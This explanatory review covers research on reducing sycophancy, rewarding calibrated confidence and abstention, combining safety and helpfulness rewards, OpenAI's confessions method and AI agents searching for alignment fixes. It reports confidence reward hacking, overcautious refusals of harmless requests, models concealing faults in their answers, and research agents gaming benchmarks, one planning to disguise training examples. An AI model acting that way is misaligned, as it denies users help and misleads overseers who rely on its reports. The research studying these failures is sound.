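In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained chat models using simulated objections from the people a piece of advice would affect, in place of human choices. When a user describes a conflict, the model lists the others involved and keeps the three most relevant. It then writes ten replies, some from those people's points of view, because its ordinary replies tend to side with the user. A frozen copy of the model judges whether each person, including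 the user, would accept or veto each reply. In the new preference pairs, replies that everyone accepts are preferred to replies that anyone vetoes.

One example is a researcher who feels too busy to write conference reviews and wants an AI to write them. The user might like a reply about putting self-care first, but the researchers who submitted the papers would probably veto it.

The researchers trained four small open models in this way. Their headline results use the same kinds of prompts as Cheng and colleagues' work on approval:

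| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a harmful act | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Distance from people's endorsement rate on everyday advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Siding with Reddit posters judged "in the wrong" | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Siding with both parties to the same dispute | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B took an explicit position on harmful acts in 15.7% of its replies before training and 85.5% afterwards, although training for replies that nobody objects to could easily have made them bland. A comparison version trained to prefer neutral replies took a position in only 0.6% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing and comforted the user more often. Rewarding neutrality removed the open approval but kept much of its effect. For example, when a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, this version replied that the user's feelings were valid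 and did not address the cheating.

The method can make a model too critical. On the Reddit posts, the trained Qwen3-8B more often condemned people who had done nothing wrong, although it showed no such bias when it judged both sides of the same dispute. Some trained models at first replied as if they were one of the people involved and described their own hurt feelings, and fixing this took an extra round of training. The researchers trained a separate version for each of the four tests, which is easier than training one model to handle all of them. The model imagines the objections itself, so they may reflect its stereotypes about what a mother-in-law or a boss would say.

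### Rewarding honest confidence

When a program can check a model's answers, a developer can reward the model for knowing how reliable its answers are. Kalai and colleagues' stated penalties do this for one confidence threshold at a time, but users rarely name a threshold. The developer can instead have the model attach a confidence to each answer and score both. A scoring rule is called proper if the model does best, on average, by stating its true probability of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, under which an answer given with confidence $c$ loses $(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong.

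Used alone, this rule can give a model a better score for an answer it knows to be wrong. A model that is right with probability $p$, and reports $p$ as its confidence, loses $p(1-p)$ points on average, or 0.24 when $p$ is 0.6. If it instead gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states zero confidence, it loses nothing. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and works out which rewards prevent it.

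Adding one point for a right answer is enough. The average reward for an honest model becomes:

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This increases with $p$, so a better answer always scores higher on average. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the average is $p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. The model then does better by giving up on every question it would probably get wrong.

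Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed. Its accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

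The balanced reward barely reduced accuracy. The double penalty reduced it most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as the formula predicts. With that penalty, accuracy fell to roughly zero on a difficult set of maths problems but hardly changed on an easier set. Training on correctness alone left the model overconfident. With the balanced reward, the model's stated confidence was close to its real accuracy on the easier maths set.

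A reward without the loophole can still go wrong in practice. One scheme passes the mathematical test and penalises overconfidence heavily, but it cut accuracy on the easiest of the difficult maths problems from 53% to 33%.

Tan and colleagues also proved that the schemes without the loophole are essentially Kalai and colleagues' penalty averaged over many thresholds, plus a fixed bonus for being right. A model trained this way doesn't need to know how cautious a user is, because the user can apply a threshold to the stated confidence. This works only if someone reads the number, and a reply can say "60%" at the end but sound certain throughout. Later preference training could also undo the effect if its reward model gives lower scores to replies that state doubt.

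### When "I don't know" pays too well

A simpler reward gives credit for abstention. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r_{\text{abs}}$ for "I don't know". Answering earns $2p-1$ on average, so the model should answer only when:

$$p>\frac{1+r_{\text{abs}}}{2}$$

They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

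| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The questions had four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, guessing did no worse than abstaining on average, and neither model abstained. When the reward was 0.3, the smaller model declined every question, including the nearly half it had answered correctly before training.

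The collapse into abstaining was a rational response to the reward if Granite couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Every question would then look about 47% likely to go well, so answering would earn −0.06 on average, while abstaining would earn 0.3. A model better able to tell them apart would still answer the questions it was sure of, as Qwen did. The training method probably also made the collapse permanent. It compares eight replies to the same question and reinforces the better ones, so once all eight are "I don't know", it has no better reply to reinforce.

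The same mechanism can fail in the other direction. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never abstained to begin with, so training had no abstentions to reinforce and the rate stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues then replaced a random 30% of the answers in its training data with "I don't know", which taught the model to abstain but not when to do so. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Reinforcement learning without those examples had produced 66% right and 34% wrong, so the examples led to eight fewer wrong answers per hundred problems but 31 fewer right ones.

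The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences in these figures mean little. In larger-scale experiments, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a reward that depended on the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Twelve training runs with four variants of the method showed no consistent gain from any of the changes they compared. Their separate selector, which decides whether to release another model's answer, did better on TriviaQA. The developer can also change a selector's threshold without retraining the model that writes the answers.

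### Keeping the scores apart

In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 Chat, one on comparisons of helpfulness and the other on comparisons of safety. The reward was based on the safety score if the prompt came from a set designed to provoke unsafe answers or if the safety score fell below a cut-off. Otherwise it was based on the helpfulness score. This meant that neither reward model had to learn two conflicting ideas of a good answer, but Llama 2 Chat still refused some harmless requests, such as one to explain how to kill a Linux process. When the reward depends only on the safety score, a safe and useful answer may earn no more than a bare refusal.

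OpenAI's safe-completion training deals with that problem by multiplying the scores. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, one reward model rates how well an answer complies with the safety policy, $s$, and another rates how helpful it is, $h$. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and the reward is:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

When the reward is the helpfulness rating multiplied by the safety rating, a dangerous answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. Suppose a bare refusal and a safe general overview are both perfectly safe, but the refusal rates 0.1 for helpfulness and the overview 0.6. The overview then earns six times as much. Helpfulness can still outweigh a minor violation, since a full answer rated 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7 and beat the overview. How strictly the model follows the policy therefore depends on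 how harshly the safety model rates borderline cases.

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained with safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other version on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful than the other version's.

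The helpfulness rating includes credit for offering alternatives when the model can't give a full answer. When asked for the exact wiring needed to set off pyrotechnics, GPT-5 withheld the figures, listed relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. The offer is reasonable here, but a model that did the same in ordinary conversations would end them with unnecessary offers. The multiplication also doesn't remove pressures within $h$, so if the helpfulness model gives higher scores to flattery or a confident tone, those traits still increase the reward.

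OpenAI's "confessions" method separates the scores more completely. After answering, the model gets a second prompt to report where the answer fell short of its instructions. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the answer. If the agent with the missing sales file loses 0.6 in reward by admitting the gap in its main report, a single combined score would need an honesty bonus of more than 0.6 to favor admitting it. With separate rewards, admitting the gap in the confession doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so even a small reward for honesty is enough.

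When OpenAI tried this with a version of GPT-5, the model often admitted faults that its main answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. The method doesn't improve the main answer, so a manager who sees only the sales report is still misled unless the product displays the confession or acts on it. A model can't confess to an error it hasn't recognised, so the method is better at exposing concealed obstacles than sincere mistakes.

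### Written priorities

Safe completions also show how a written policy is used in training. For the supervised stage, OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it and records the model's reasoning and answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. Each training example pairs the recorded reasoning and answer with the original prompt, without the policy, so the model learns to apply rules that aren't in its prompt. During reinforcement learning, the same policy defines the safety score.

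OpenAI and Anthropic have published broader documents about how their models should behave that address these pressures. OpenAI's Model Spec rejects sycophancy and says the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In October 2025, OpenAI added that models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 rules out flattery and optimising for engagement or reliance, and treats needless caveats and deliberate vagueness as faults.

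OpenAI's ranking conflicts with some of the feedback described earlier. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged one, and participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were less satisfied with a refusal than with a falsehood. A developer who trains on both such ratings and a written ranking has to decide which takes priority, and publishing the ranking doesn't reveal that decision.

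Evidence of compliance is mixed. OpenAI treated teasers as a fault and reduced them in GPT-5.3 Instant, and Anthropic measured a fall in sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5. But Claude Opus 4.6 broke Huang and colleagues' rather broad rule on engagement hooks in about a third of checks. Claude Opus 5's promise to a suicidal user that it was "not going anywhere" is hard to reconcile with the aim of avoiding reliance, though it could also be ordinary kindness. Broad principles leave a lot of room for such disputes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that constitutions have tended to prioritise safety limits and haven't been enough to stop models from siding with users in personal conflicts.

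### Letting AI agents search for corrections

Finding a correction that works takes much trial and error, which AI agents can now do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten failures for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, describe it in a short paper, train a small open model for about half an hour and receive the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Another model checked the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

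The ten failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) and concealing uncertainty. The leading methods reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. In two comparisons of different setups, the full team closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original sycophancy scores and perfect scores.

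The agents' ideas also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning idea was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they do see the result as a reason to let agents produce candidates that people can refine.

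Most of these searches did little to check whether fixing one problem caused another. Each team worked on a single failure and checked for side effects only in general knowledge, maths and following instructions. A method that eliminated sycophancy by making the model needlessly harsh could have passed these checks.

In a later, stricter experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the failures or increased refusals of harmless requests. After about 60 hours, training on about 2,400 examples had brought the Opus model to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

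Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A few agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, including one that planned to disguise sycophancy examples as a "generic pressure pattern". None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying especially hard to avoid detection.

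Agents can only improve what people already know how to measure. The ten failures did not include prolonging conversations, so no published study of this kind has yet tested this approach on engagement hooks.
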